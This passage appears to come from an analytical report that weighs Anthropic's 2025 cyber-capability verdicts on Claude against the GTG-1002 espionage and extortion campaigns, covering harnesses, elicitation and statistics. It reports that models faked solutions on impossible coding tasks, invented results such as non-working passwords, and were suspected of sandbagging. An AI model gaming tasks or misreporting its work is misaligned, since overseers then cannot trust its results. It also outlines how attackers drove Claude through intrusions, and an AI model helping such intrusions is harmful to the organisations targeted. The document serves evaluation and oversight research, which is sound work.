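The comparison between the models is safe for Sonnet 4 and a little less so for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's post on cyber defence called Sonnet 4.5 "comparable or superior" to Opus 4.1 in many aspects of cybersecurity, but did not claim this for every aspect. Anthropic had also deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, read the card's charts as showing a jump from 0% to 80% on three networks but a setback on a fourth. With five attempts per network, 80% means four successes, with a 95% confidence interval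 from about 28% to over 99%, so neither the jumps nor the setback can be measured precisely. GTG-1002 relied on ordinary security tools, so the skills Anthropic chose not to improve were probably not the ones that mattered most, and the comparison is likely to hold for either model.

That leaves the meaning of "mostly autonomous".

### End-to-end success or a share of the steps

"Mostly autonomous" can mean carrying out most of the steps or succeeding from start to finish with almost no help, which is what Anthropic tested on the simulated networks. Claude clearly carried out most of the steps in the GTG-1002 campaign, but whether it did so with almost no help depends on what the operators contributed when they stopped to review its work.

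An operator who would approve every plan adds nothing to the model's skill, and the intrusion would have gone just as well without one. But an operator who rejects a false password or picks the better of two leads supplies judgement that the model lacked. Anthropic did not report how often GTG-1002's operators rejected a plan or corrected a mistake. Claude was close to working alone if they did so once in 50 reviews, but not if they did so in half of them.

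Invented results therefore count against end-to-end autonomy more than the approvals do. In November, Anthropic similarly called invented results an obstacle to "fully autonomous" attacks, but wrote that Claude had conducted operations "largely autonomously". Most readers would take "largely" to mean the same as "mostly" in the September document, and on that reading the two documents conflict.

The September card also gives some support to the share-of-steps reading. For its threat model of serious attacks by less sophisticated groups, Anthropic wrote that the danger generally requires "substantial automation of most parts of a cyber kill chain". This standard concerns how much of the work a model does, so a model could meet it even if a person approved each stage. A test of unaided success from start to finish is stricter, and a model that fails it could still pose the danger.

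The argument therefore holds if "mostly autonomous" means that the model carried out most of the steps on its own. If it means that the model could succeed from start to finish without help, the campaign does not prove the assessors wrong, because nobody outside the investigation knows how much the operators' corrections contributed.

### How a campaign succeeds with an unreliable model

GTG-1002 breached four of its 30 targets, according to VentureBeat. The attackers did not need the model to be reliable, so this low success rate is weaker evidence than it seems that the assessors judged its capability correctly.

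Suppose Claude and its operators had a 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 targets. On average, they would break into 30 × 0.1 = 3 of them. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one success is about 96%. The chance of four or more successes is about 35%, so VentureBeat's count of four would be unremarkable.

With the same 10% success rate, a model would fail all five of a tester's attempts on one simulated network 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The tester would therefore probably record the network as unsolved, even though an intelligence service using the same model would probably compromise several targets.

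The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The attempts are independent. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because all the intrusions used the same framework. Suppose instead that the framework has an even chance of working at all, and gives a 20% chance per target if it does. The expected number of successes is still three, but the chance of at least one falls to about 50%.
- Every target is equally hard. Dropping this assumption does no harm as long as the attempts stay independent. If five targets each had a 60% chance of falling and the other 25 had none, the expected number would again be three, and the chance of at least one would rise to 99%.
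- One failure does not spoil the next attempt. A victim that noticed the intruders could have warned others, and Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, which stopped further attempts through them.
- Each target gets a single attempt. An attacker who can retry unnoticed does better than the formula predicts.

Four successes in 30 are weak evidence about how capable the model was, because they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 31%. That rate is for Claude, its framework and its operators together, so Claude's alone would presumably be lower. However, Anthropic's simulated networks had no defenders, unlike real organisations, so the same system might have done considerably better on them than it did in the field.

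The few successes are consistent with the conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 could not reliably complete an intrusion by itself, but they do not show that such a model is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the general point in a post about cyber competitions, citing the truism that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders need to succeed every time.

### What better elicitation might have added

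Anthropic warned in the Sonnet 4.5 card that looser limits, better harnesses and repeated trials might bring out more ability than its scores showed. It called this a possible "sizable overhang" and listed it among the "main takeaways" in the introduction to the cyber chapter. The conclusion about current models, 13 pages later, does not repeat the warning or adjust for it.

Repeated trials have the best-measured effect. On CyberGym, 30 trials without the $2 limit more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's success at reproducing known flaws, and the share of projects in which it found a new flaw rose from 5% to over 33%. Most of the increase in reproduced flaws probably came from repetition rather than from removing the limit, because the average trial without the limit cost $1.53 and the average successful one cost $0.81. Even with 30 trials, Sonnet 4.5 failed to reproduce about a third of the known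 flaws.

In its defence post, Anthropic wrote that "models several generations older" also performed impressively when the evaluations were run many times. This matters for the campaign because it suggests that single-attempt scores had understated the capability of the older models on sale in early September.

Larger token budgets seem to have mattered less for models of that period. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compares models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. UK AISI reran some of its private tests with up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular reran some of its own with up to 1,000 turns. Both groups of models improved with larger budgets, but the older ones improved less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. UK AISI explained that many earlier models soon stopped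 making progress because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so extra budget mostly raised the cost.

All the models that GTG-1002 could have used belong to the older group, so testers who gave them modest token budgets probably underestimated them by less than they would have underestimated a newer model. This only partly defends the 2025 assessments, because UK AISI did not name the models in its comparison, and Anthropic published its token limits for CyberGym but not for the simulated networks, where a long attack could easily run out of tokens.

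UK AISI's later tests on its 32-step corporate network show that short runs can underestimate a model's capability. According to AISI, no model finished that network with a budget below 30 million tokens. The runs of Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 that stopped at 10 million were therefore very unlikely to succeed, however capable the models were. Only Sonnet 4.5's five failed runs of up to 100 million tokens are informative. A model that finished 30% of the time would fail all five about 17% of the time, so Sonnet 4.5 might still be able to finish the network occasionally, but not reliably.

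The harness had the largest measured effect, in the early study of Incalmo, which tested the same models on the same networks with and without it.

| Change in the test | Models | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built attack harness | Six language models | From no completed attack on ten networks to full or partial success on nine | Anthropic |
| 30 trials and no $2 limit, instead of one trial | Sonnet 4.5 | Known flaws reproduced: 28.9% to 66.7% | Anthropic |
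| 50 million tokens instead of 10 million | Models from before and during November 2025 | About 8% of tasks newly solved; smaller gains for older models | AISI |
| Two weeks of work on the harness | One unnamed leading model | Nearly 10 percentage points | UK AISI |

These effects cannot be added together because they overlap and come from different tasks. No published re-test has run Sonnet 4, Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 on the same realistic networks with and without a good harness and a large budget, so how much capability the assessors missed cannot be estimated in percentage points.

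The table points to the most serious weakness in the September assessment, that Anthropic ran the networks without Incalmo. This was a reasonable way to find out what Sonnet 4.5 could do with standard tools, and Anthropic had for some time expected harnesses like Incalmo to lose their importance. But GTG-1002 had a purpose-built harness, so the model's failure without one was poor evidence about what a similar group could achieve.

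A hypothetical model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have a 60% chance of failing all 25 attempts on the five unsolved networks. With one attempt at each of 30 targets, it would have a 45% chance of at least one success. If a harness raised its success rate to 10% per target, that chance would rise to 96%. An assessor who saw only the 25 failures could not tell whether a harness could produce such an improvement.

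Another group's results for Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the networks and the set-up. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports a 50% success rate for the model on a different collection of cyber ranges, where every model used a "red team agent" harness. The result is not comparable with Anthropic's, because the ranges may have been easier, but it makes the five unsolved networks harder to treat as a general measure of what the model could do.

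The testers appear to have made a real effort at elicitation. For the Sonnet 4.5 challenges, Irregular used techniques designed to get the most out of the model. In the earlier Claude 4 evaluation, Irregular noticed that models ran only a few commands at a time and told them to combine several. Opus 4 did so and was more likely to complete challenges than previous Claude models, while Sonnet 3.7 barely changed its behaviour. However, the testers were trying to maximise scores on individual challenges, whereas GTG-1002 designed a system for running whole intrusions.

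The day after the release, thezvi raised the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 might instead have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic found that the model often recognised alignment tests as tests. But nothing in the published cyber results indicates sandbagging, and a lack of ability explains the failures at least as well. Older models did worse on most of the same tasks, and Claude had also failed the hardest challenges in public competitions months earlier.

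The same post argued that the right harness might be enough to close the "critical gap", and that the next model might well do so anyway. The gap closed quickly. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had finished UK AISI's corporate network, and AISI reported that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The forecast was right, but this does not show that Sonnet 4.5 already had the ability in September, because the later model may have succeeded as a result of better training.

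### What Anthropic said outside the system cards

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described Claude as improving from a high-school to an undergraduate level at capture-the-flag challenges within a year. It also distinguished the models' failures on large simulated networks from their success there with a purpose-built toolkit, which the September verdict did not do. Anthropic still judged that the models of the time did not substantially raise national security risks.

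By July, Anthropic was calling this a "crucial period" for AI and cybersecurity.

Competitions produced the most revealing results. Anthropic quietly entered Claude in seven between February and June 2025, mostly against human teams, and a researcher presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON that August.

| Competition | Month | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate cyber defence, qualifier | February | 10th of 28 teams, though under lighter attack than the human teams |
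| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students | March | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 challenges |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | March | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Western collegiate cyber defence, regional | March | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | April | Solved none |
| DEF CON qualifier | April | Solved none |
| Airbnb, for teams from technology companies | June | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

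Every competition except the Airbnb one took place before the Claude 4 models came out, so older models produced most of these results. PlaidCTF was hard for people too; about 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing.

Claude's rankings don't reflect how quickly it worked. In the Airbnb competition, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. In the HackTheBox event, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. With an on-time start, it would have finished 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams. Part of its speed came from running several copies at once on different challenges, and Anthropic remarked that adding copies is arguably easier than finding more human experts.

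This closely resembles GTG-1002, in which Claude worked very fast on fairly simple tasks in parallel while a person checked on it occasionally. Someone who knew these results in August would have been less surprised by the campaign than someone who had read only the system cards.

The competitions also showed that Claude's performance depended on the framework around it. In PicoCTF, it progressed most slowly when a researcher copied the challenges into a chat window by hand. It did far better with direct access to a Kali Linux machine, which Anthropic gave as an example of how "naive evaluation" can underestimate a model. Without good support, Claude could also lose track of its task. One server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters, which filled Claude's context window until it lost track of logging in. In one of the defence competitions, it began to write about philosophy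 instead of working. GTG-1002's software kept the state of each attack outside the model, which would have protected the model from some of these failures.

In the post on cyber defence that accompanied the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote, "We believe we are now at an inflection point for AI's impact on cybersecurity." It cited a US government competition in which teams used AI to search millions of lines of code for flaws, as well as the extortion case and other misuse on its own platform. It expected that progress "could become quite fast".

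An inflection point is compatible with the card's conclusion about catastrophe, since a tool can become very useful to attackers without letting them cause a disaster. It is harder to reconcile with the remark about autonomy. The post omits that remark but says that many of the model's capabilities did not yet match those of security professionals. The post is also imperfect evidence of what Anthropic expected based on the tests alone. It is dated 3 October, more than two weeks after the company detected GTG-1002, so its writers may have known about the campaign.

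When Anthropic disclosed the campaign, it referred back to the inflection-point statement and said it was based on evaluations showing cyber capabilities "doubling in six months". The published figure that best matches this is Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score with ten attempts, which was about twice Sonnet 3.7's. A doubled score on one set of puzzles does not show that cyber capability doubled overall, and the attackers did not have Sonnet 4.5.

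Anthropic had predicted that attackers' use of AI would keep developing, but it admitted some surprise at the speed and scale, more than at any single technical feat. In the full report, it wrote that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale".

### The public debate

Soon after the disclosure, baybar disputed the card in *baybar's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong. The post quoted the red-teamers' remark and argued that the campaign showed "mostly-autonomous and advanced" operations were possible with Sonnet 4.5. Because the attack took place before that model's release, the post reasoned that the ability must have emerged in an earlier one, presumably Opus 4.1 but possibly Sonnet 4. It concluded that Anthropic had underestimated a dangerous capability, and that people would keep discovering what models could do for months or even years after release.

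The commenter who gave the best reply accepted the card's wording and wrote that Sonnet 4.5 may well have been incapable of advanced operations, but that this hardly matters if simple ones are enough. GTG-1002 had used common tools that are not hard to learn, and many organisations are easy targets. The commenter thought convincing fraudulent emails were probably a greater threat to security than anything in the report, although they sound less impressive.

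This reply corrects the original post on one point. The campaign did not show that Claude could carry out advanced operations, because Anthropic stressed how little the group had relied on new techniques. But the red-teamers had also doubted that the model could work mostly autonomously, and the ease of the work does not justify that doubt. If anything, it helps explain the mistake, since testers who look for expert skill may pay too little attention to how much routine work a model can do on its own.

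Another commenter suggested that Anthropic might have written the card with the campaign in mind and decided that the campaign was not "mostly-autonomous". On that end-to-end reading, there would be no contradiction. Nothing published confirms this, and the commenter still agreed that the card understated the model's capabilities. If the suggestion is right, Anthropic's assessors understood the model better than the card's readers could, because readers could not have known that the phrase excluded an operation like GTG-1002.

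### Which ability the assessors underestimated

The red-teamers most clearly underestimated how well a model could do routine intrusion work across many targets when given a purpose-built harness and a few minutes of human review at each main step. The right measures of this ability are the share of steps the model performs and the operator time each target requires. On both, the campaign went well beyond what the red-teamers' remark would lead a reader to expect. This holds whether GTG-1002 used Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, because Sonnet 4.5 was probably at least as good as either at this kind of work. The size of the error is unknown because Anthropic published no pre-release figure for either measure.

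There is no good evidence that the assessors underestimated the model's ability to complete an intrusion without help or to solve expert-level problems. Sonnet 4.5 failed UK AISI's network test even with a large budget, and GTG-1002's operators still had to catch invented results.

Anthropic was at least partly aware of the missing ability. It had seen in February what a harness could do, had watched Claude solve easy competition challenges quickly, and had warned of an overhang in the same chapter as the verdict. Its mistake was to base a conclusion about autonomy on tests without a harness, and to state it without saying that a well-equipped attacker might get much more out of the model.

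## Testing whether the verdicts were broadly right

Anthropic's firmest conclusion about the Claude models of 2025 was that they lacked catastrophic hacking capabilities, and no publicly known event contradicts this. The company's accounts of the two campaigns describe stolen data and extortion demands but mention no disruption to essential services.

Defenders of the verdicts can add that the attackers used ordinary methods. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's custom software "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities" and that the group relied very little on advanced exploit development. Claude wrote attack code for flaws it found in particular targets, but Anthropic did not report that Claude found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

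The extortionist's methods were also common. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ransomware incidents that Google's Mandiant consultants investigated in 2025. A third began with the confirmed or suspected use of a software flaw, most often in a common VPN or firewall. Some of the attackers used the tunnelling tool that the extortionist had Claude disguise.

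The assessors had also noticed weaknesses like those the attackers ran into. In February, Anthropic found that Sonnet 3.7 had difficulty chaining steps together on its own, and GTG-1002 later built software that did much of the chaining. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test in which several models received impossible coding tasks. Sonnet 4 faked or forced a solution 70% of the time, and Opus 4.1 did so 80% of the time. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 28% and 45%. Anthropic designed the test to provoke cheating, and it did not involve hacking, but a model that fakes coding solutions might well report a password that does not work.

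This is a good defence of the conclusion about catastrophe. But Anthropic's threat models also covered less extreme harm, so an assessor has to compare the campaigns with each threat model.

### A sharp rise in small attacks

The extortionist potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. The table compares this number with the published totals, some of which come from leak sites, where extortion gangs name their victims and publish stolen data.

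| Source | What it counts | Total | Average per month | 17 as a share of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIIC | Claimed or reported attacks worldwide, 2024 | 5,289 | 441 | 3.9% |
| Comparitech | Recorded ransomware attacks worldwide, 2025 | 7,419 | 618 | 2.7% |
| Check Point Research | New leak-site victims, 2025 | Not given | 520 to 540 | 3.2% |
| FBI | Ransomware complaints, 2025 | 3,611 | 301 | Not comparable |
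| FBI | Data breach complaints, 2025 | 3,963 | 330 | Not comparable |

The official worldwide count comes from CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025). CTIIC, part of the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence, counts cases in which criminals steal data and demand payment without encrypting anything, so its definition fits the extortion campaign well. The 2025 figures come from two company reports, Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*. The targeted organisations had confirmed only 1,173 of the 7,419 attacks Comparitech counted, and the rest were criminals' claims.

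The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to a US agency, while the extortionist's victims were in several countries. The FBI received 89,129 complaints of extortion, but this number is misleading here because it received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals typically threaten to publish intimate images.

One operator's 17 victims are too few to show that attacks rose nationally or worldwide. If the monthly total varied only by chance around 530, it would typically differ from the average by about 23, which is more than 17. The real variation is much larger. GuidePoint Security's *Q2 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) found that the number of victims named on leak sites fell by 22.9% in the second quarter of 2025, which includes June, the most likely month of the extortion campaign. From a base of 530 a month, that would be a fall of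 about 120 victims a month. Totals also vary by tracker. Comparitech's total for 2024 is 342 higher than CTIIC's.

The 17 may not have been additional victims either, because the criminal might have attacked some of them without Claude, or another gang might have attacked them first. Anthropic did not say whether the criminal named them on a leak site, so some may also be missing from every count.

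Attacks rose by 32% in 2025 according to Comparitech, and leak-site posts rose by almost 50% according to Sadayappan and colleagues. These increases do not show that AI was responsible, since CTIIC recorded a 77% rise in 2023, before Claude Code existed. Sadayappan and colleagues also warned against using leak sites alone to count attacks, because gangs usually post only victims who refuse to negotiate or pay. If fewer victims pay, posts can increase even if attacks do not. Some gangs also invent victims or repost old ones.

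The same statistics are less reassuring about what one person could do with Claude. Check Point Research tracked 85 leak sites in the third quarter of 2025. Together they posted 530 victims a month, or about six per site, and 47 groups posted fewer than ten in the whole quarter. The extortionist potentially affected 17 organisations in about a month. Leak sites understate the groups' activity because they leave out most victims who pay, and Comparitech cites a survey in which nearly half of companies paid. If half of all victims paid and were not posted, the average group would have attacked about 12 organisations a month, still fewer than the extortionist's 17.

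A small number of such operators could cause a noticeable rise. A 20% increase on 530 victims a month is 106, or about six people working at the extortionist's pace, if all their victims were additional. If half of all victims never appear on a leak site, it would take about 12. Such a rise therefore depends on how many criminals adopt the method as well as on the model, and evaluators cannot predict that number by testing the model.

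The evidence suggests that Claude could help one criminal attack as many organisations as a typical gang does. A dramatic rise in small attacks would require that ability, but the evidence does not show that Claude caused such a rise in 2025.

### Serious attacks by less skilled groups

The extortion campaign tests the threat model of high-consequence attacks by less sophisticated groups better than the GTG-1002 campaign does, because GTG-1002 had ample resources and, in Anthropic's view, state backing. The extortion victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, where an attack can put lives at risk. But the criminal took data instead of encrypting machines, and Anthropic reported no interruption to care.

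The financial harm was also far below the level of a catastrophe. If the damage was $10 million for each of the 17 organisations, which is within Anthropic's range for attacks on large companies, the total would be $170 million, or between 0.02% and 0.2% of Anthropic's estimate of the annual cost of cyberattacks. This total is probably too high, since not all the victims were large companies. The extortionist's demands, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000, were well below the 2025 average of $1.34 million that Sadayappan and colleagues cite. The largest known ransom is the $75 million that a Fortune 50 company paid in 2024, according to CTIIC.

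These figures leave out some of the harm, such as the loss to patients whose medical records are stolen and the help that stolen export-controlled documents can give a foreign military. Even so, the campaign looks like serious crime on a familiar scale, which fits well with the conclusion about catastrophe.

### Advanced and state-backed groups

GTG-1002 is harder to judge because Anthropic did not report how many organisations this group, or a similar one, could attack in the same time without AI. Leak sites do not provide that figure either, because spies have no reason to announce their victims.

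Claude's effect depends on the group's earlier results, as two hypothetical baselines show. If the group had previously attacked ten organisations a month and broken into two, then with 30 targets and four intrusions, Claude would have tripled the group's attempts and doubled its successes. If the group had previously attacked 30 and broken into eight, Claude would have saved labour but halved the number of successes.

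Anthropic's description is closer to the second case in one respect. The company wrote that the framework let the group reach an "operational scale typically associated with nation-state campaigns" with little direct human involvement. If the scale was typical for a state, Claude mainly reduced the number of people needed. That is still uplift, because a state could use the freed staff to run more campaigns, but nobody has shown that this state did.

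The campaign's method closely matches Anthropic's May scenario of elite attackers running many operations in parallel. But the operations in that scenario were attacks of a kind that can cause economic catastrophe, whereas the group behind the campaign was collecting intelligence.

The number of intrusions may also be a poor measure of the harm. Anthropic confirmed that the group had gained access to high-value targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. One intrusion into a sensitive agency can do more damage than 30 into ordinary firms, and the damage may take years to become public. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed any access the group had already passed to other teams. The conclusion about catastrophe fits what is known so far, but there is less public evidence on this threat model than on the others.

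### Whether anything could have contradicted the verdicts

A verdict is informative only if some result would have changed it. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for hacking, so readers cannot tell what result would have led it to judge a model dangerous. Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges in May, but Anthropic could have published the same verdict if it had solved 45.

Anthropic handled its tests of AI research differently in the same document. For one set of tasks, it set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. A lower score would rule out the dangerous level of ability, and a higher one would require closer scrutiny. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365. Anthropic acknowledged that the boundary between weak and strong performance on these tasks was subjective, but readers could still check whether a model had crossed the threshold.

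The lack of a threshold also led Anthropic to test less. Anthropic explained in the addendum for Opus 4.1 that its policy set no formal threshold for hacking and that "as such" it had run only a subset of its cyber tests. The verdict on that model was therefore hard to contradict and rested on less evidence.

Real-world events were also unlikely to contradict the verdicts, because Anthropic's policy counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could help cause a great deal of crime without contradicting the verdicts. The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with total reported losses of $20.9 billion, and a single $200 billion incident would be almost ten times as large. The FBI's figure is incomplete, and for ransomware it usually leaves out lost business and repair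 costs, but the gap is still very large.

The events of 2025 are weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because almost any plausible year of cybercrime would have been consistent with them. The verdicts may still be true, and they are useful to readers who want to know whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which is what Anthropic designed its policy to prevent.

### Detection and undetected misuse

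The harm also depended on how quickly Anthropic stopped the attackers. It banned the accounts behind both campaigns and caught GTG-1002 within weeks. The small number of victims therefore partly reflects Anthropic's monitoring, not just the limits of the models' abilities.

If the extortionist had continued at the same pace for a year, the count would have reached 204 organisations, or about 2.7% of Comparitech's total for 2025. That would have been very damaging, but it would not have raised the total dramatically. Detection therefore doesn't explain why one operator didn't change the worldwide figures. It matters more for GTG-1002, which might have broken into many more valuable targets if it had kept going.

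Detection counts in favour of Anthropic's judgement that Sonnet 4.5 was very unlikely to enable catastrophic operations, because that judgement may have rested partly on safeguards. But it cannot support the separate claim that current models lacked the necessary capabilities, because an attacker who got the same capabilities from a model running on private computers would not face that monitoring.

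Anthropic can also count only the misuse it finds. It wrote that the sustained nature of GTG-1002's attack eventually triggered detection, so a slower or smaller operation might have gone unnoticed. If Anthropic caught half of all extortionists working like GTG-2002, it missed one; if it caught one in 20, it missed 19, who together might have attacked more than 300 organisations a month. That many attacks would be hard to reconcile with Check Point Research's steady count of about 530 victims a month, unless most of the organisations those 19 attacked paid or never appeared on a leak site. The monthly totals therefore put a rough limit on undetected extortion, but no similar limit exists for espionage.

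### The "dropped substantially" statement

In November, Anthropic wrote that the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks had "dropped substantially" and that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out large-scale attacks like GTG-1002's. About six weeks earlier, it had concluded that current models could not substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events.

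The two statements are compatible if "sophisticated" and "large-scale" attacks can fall short of catastrophe, as both campaigns did. But the November statement is very close to the September threat model in which less sophisticated groups carry out more serious attacks. A newer model also cannot explain why the barriers fell, because GTG-1002 used an older one.

GTG-1002 is weak evidence for the claim about less experienced groups, because the group was well resourced and built its own framework. The extortion case is better evidence, since one person apparently did the work of a team. Anthropic also had some incentive to reach a striking conclusion, because it used the report to encourage companies to adopt AI for defence. Still, someone who had read only the September conclusion would not have expected Anthropic to describe the same generation of models this way so soon afterwards.

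### Telling a correct verdict from a lucky one

Anthropic's verdict was correct if the models could not have caused a catastrophe. If they could have, but nobody tried or someone stopped the attempt in time, the verdict was wrong and Anthropic was lucky. In the same way, an inspector who approves a bridge with a cracked beam is wrong about its strength, even if the bridge stands because no heavy lorry crosses it that year.

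The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for choosing between these possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 10% chance that a model had catastrophic capabilities, and a 5% chance that, if it did, someone would use it to cause a catastrophe within a year of its release. A year without a catastrophe would lower the 10% only to about 9.5%. If the 5% had been 50%, the same year would lower the 10% to about 5%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been if the model had been capable of causing one.

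Anthropic's reasons for the verdict are more useful evidence. One was that Sonnet 4.5 failed the hardest challenges, and the other was that it could not work mostly autonomously. The campaigns do not contradict the first reason, but GTG-1002 weakened the second. The verdict could still be correct, but it had less support than Anthropic thought.

It would also help to know what stopped the failed intrusions. If most failed because Claude invented results or lost track of the task, the models' own limits kept the harm down, but luck and monitoring played a larger part if most ended because Anthropic closed the accounts halfway through. Anthropic could answer this by publishing how far each of the roughly 30 attempts got. Researchers could also retest the older models with a harness like GTG-1002's, on networks with active defenders.

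On present evidence, the narrow verdict about catastrophe was probably correct, and not just by luck, mainly because neither campaign showed Claude doing the expert work that Anthropic associated with the most dangerous attacks. The evidence supports much less confidence that the models gave criminals and spies no substantial help, and Anthropic never clearly claimed that.

### Conditions that would have counted as failure

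Anthropic could have made its verdicts easier to check by stating before each release what would show them to be wrong. The following conditions are examples, and other numbers would also be reasonable.

| Condition for failure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Within a month, one person uses the model to extort at least twice as many organisations as the average leak-site group names | Apparently met by the extortionist, with 17 against about six, though Anthropic called the 17 only "potentially" affected |
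| A group attacks at least ten organisations in parallel, with people doing no more than a fifth of the work, and breaks into at least one | Apparently met by GTG-1002, if Anthropic's estimate of the human effort is right |
| The model performs a step that the attackers could not have done themselves, and the incident causes at least $1 billion in damage | No known case |

The first condition tests for uplift to ordinary criminals, and the second tests whether advanced groups can run more operations at once. Meeting either would not show that a model was catastrophic, but the developer would have to explain why its tests had not predicted the result and say whether its safeguards were still adequate. Only the third would directly challenge the conclusion about catastrophe, and its limit is set far below the policy's hundreds of billions so that it could give a warning in time.

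These conditions cannot fairly be used to fault Anthropic in hindsight, because once the campaigns' results are known, it is easy to choose conditions that they meet. Fixing the conditions in advance would have kept critics from treating every misuse of Claude as proof of a bad assessment. It would also have kept Anthropic from treating any outcome short of a catastrophe as consistent with a good one.

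### The forecast of rapid improvement

In September 2025, Anthropic predicted that cyber capabilities would keep improving, "potentially quite quickly". The performance of 2026 models can show whether this forecast was right, but not what the attackers' older models could do.

The forecast was right. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, just over six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI concluded that the new model could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, which is close to the ability that Anthropic had found missing in Sonnet 4.5. But the version that UK AISI first tested could not finish a simulated attack involving industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way.

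Anthropic's forecast was also vague. It gave no date and named no task, so even a modest improvement would have fitted it. A more testable version would have predicted that a model would complete, within a year, a network attack that takes a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview would have met that prediction in about six months.

Anthropic also forecast in its August 2025 threat report that operations like the extortionist's would become increasingly common. By September 2026, it had found that every class of attacker it investigated was working the way GTG-1002 had. This supports the forecast, although Anthropic was judging its own prediction from its own investigations, and many of the later attackers had stronger models.
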